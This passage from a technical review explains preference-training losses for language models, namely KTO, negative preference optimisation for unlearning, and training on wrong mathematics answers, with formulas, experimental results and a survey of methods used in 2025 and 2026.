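Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for the kind of data that thumbs up and thumbs down produce. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who showed that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let r be log(p/p₀), the change in a reply's log probability since training began, and let σ be the sigmoid function. The loss is

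- for a good reply: λ(good) · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- for a bad reply: λ(bad) · σ(β(r − z))

The reference point z estimates how far the model has moved overall. The program computes it by matching prompts with replies to other prompts. If training raises the probability of every reply, z rises too and the loss on good replies doesn't improve.

The push on a reply is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is greatest when r equals z and shrinks as r moves away from z in either direction. With β at 0.1, this factor falls from 0.25 to 0.045 when r is 30 below z, so a flagged reply that has become very improbable receives little further push. The factor is equally small when r is 30 above z, meaning that the reply has become much more probable despite the flag. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such labels may be wrong and that ignoring them protects the model from noise. They acknowledge that KTO could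 also ignore a correct flag on a fault that is hard to train away.

In its main experiments, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. To test whether KTO still benefited from the pairs, the paper also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on only one reply per prompt. This removed 72% of the data, but GPT-4 still preferred the model's replies to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, compared with 60.0% for DPO with the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error.

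In another test, they discarded 90% of the good replies, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and a Llama model trained with KTO still beat one trained with DPO. But they also raised the weight on good replies, λ(good), to 13.33, which gave them a third more total weight than the bad ones. Good replies can evidently be few and unpaired, but the test doesn't show that a model can do without them.

KTO has better evidence from dialogue than most of these methods. In 214 conversations, human judges preferred the KTO-trained Mistral model's reply to the dataset's own reply in 72.9% of cases. The figure for the DPO-trained model was 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. The conversations had several turns, but each model wrote only one reply per conversation, and the training labels came from preference data, not from users pressing thumbs down. The researchers didn't compare KTO with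 CRINGE or Director.

KTO did no worse when its pairs were split, while binary CRINGE trailed the pairwise version by several points. The two results came from different models and judges, but the choice of loss may well matter as much as the pairing.

### Negative preference optimisation: bad replies alone

Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred reply from DPO altogether, which gives the loss of negative preference optimisation (NPO):

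L = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Its gradient is that of the reversed loss multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β)

W starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.77 once the reply is a hundred times less probable and to 0.12 once it is a trillion times less probable. In a simplified model, the researchers proved that the distance from the original model grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, but in proportion to the number of steps under the reversed loss. NPO therefore delays the collapse described earlier but sets no fixed limit on the drift.

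They tested it on the fictitious authors mentioned earlier. The goal was to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers to questions about those authors statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never read about them. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO succeeded, and KTO failed. At 10%, only NPO combined with likelihood training on the remaining biographies succeeded while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Giving this likelihood training more weight even improved the forgetting, up to a point.

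These results don't transfer easily to a chatbot. In unlearning, a fluent answer with the wrong facts counts as success, because the model is supposed to have forgotten the right ones. A user who flags a wrong answer wants the correct one, and NPO gives the model no information about what that is.

### Learning from wrong answers in mathematics

The strongest evidence for training on bad outputs alone comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and checked the answers with a program. One version of the training raised the probability of correct answers, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones.

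For wrong answers, the loss on each token is its probability p. This pushes the token's logit down by p(1 − p) and raises every other token's logit by p times that other token's own probability. These are the unlikelihood pushes multiplied by 1 − p. A comma with probability 0.99 therefore gets a push of only about 0.01, while a token with probability 0.05 gets almost the same push as under unlikelihood.

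The table gives the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model solved in one attempt, or at least once in 256 attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
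| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced nearly all of the improvement on MATH without reducing the range of problems the model could solve. Training on correct answers alone did reduce that range, because the model concentrated on solutions it had already found. Adding correct answers at a tenth of the weight worked slightly better than using only wrong ones.

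Zhu and colleagues attribute this success to what the model already knew. Given enough attempts, it could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems before any training, so probability taken from a wrong answer had a good chance of going to a right one. Unlikelihood and CRINGE also depend on the model's own alternatives, but a chatbot that keeps changing the subject may not have good alternatives. The program presumably made few labelling errors, and it checked fresh answers throughout training, so the penalty for a mistake stopped once the model no longer made it. A thumbs down, by contrast, applies to a single reply from an older version of the model. The researchers didn't test the method in dialogue.

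### What researchers used in 2025 and 2026

Lowering the probability of bad outputs had become routine by then, mostly through losses other than unlikelihood and CRINGE. Wang and colleagues, who tracked negative updates through whole training runs, describe DPO as widely used for fixed preference pairs and NPO as a standard baseline for making models forget. They also cite PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to a prompt against their average and penalises those below it. With NPO alone, negative updates steadily moved the model towards the answers it gave after training. They didn't do this in PPO or GRPO, where they mainly held back the positive updates, which may keep a model trying different answers.

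KTO was also an established method. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as well suited to limited or unbalanced feedback, and *SLIME* (2026) presents it as an alternative to DPO when there are no pairs. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) treats NPO as an existing method for unlearning. Few researchers appear to have adopted the pairwise CRINGE loss.

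These papers show what researchers used, but companies may have used their users' flags differently. In the two Meta projects described earlier, Han and colleagues and Nie and colleagues fed users' reactions into predictive models, so a thumbs down didn't need to be paired with a better reply.
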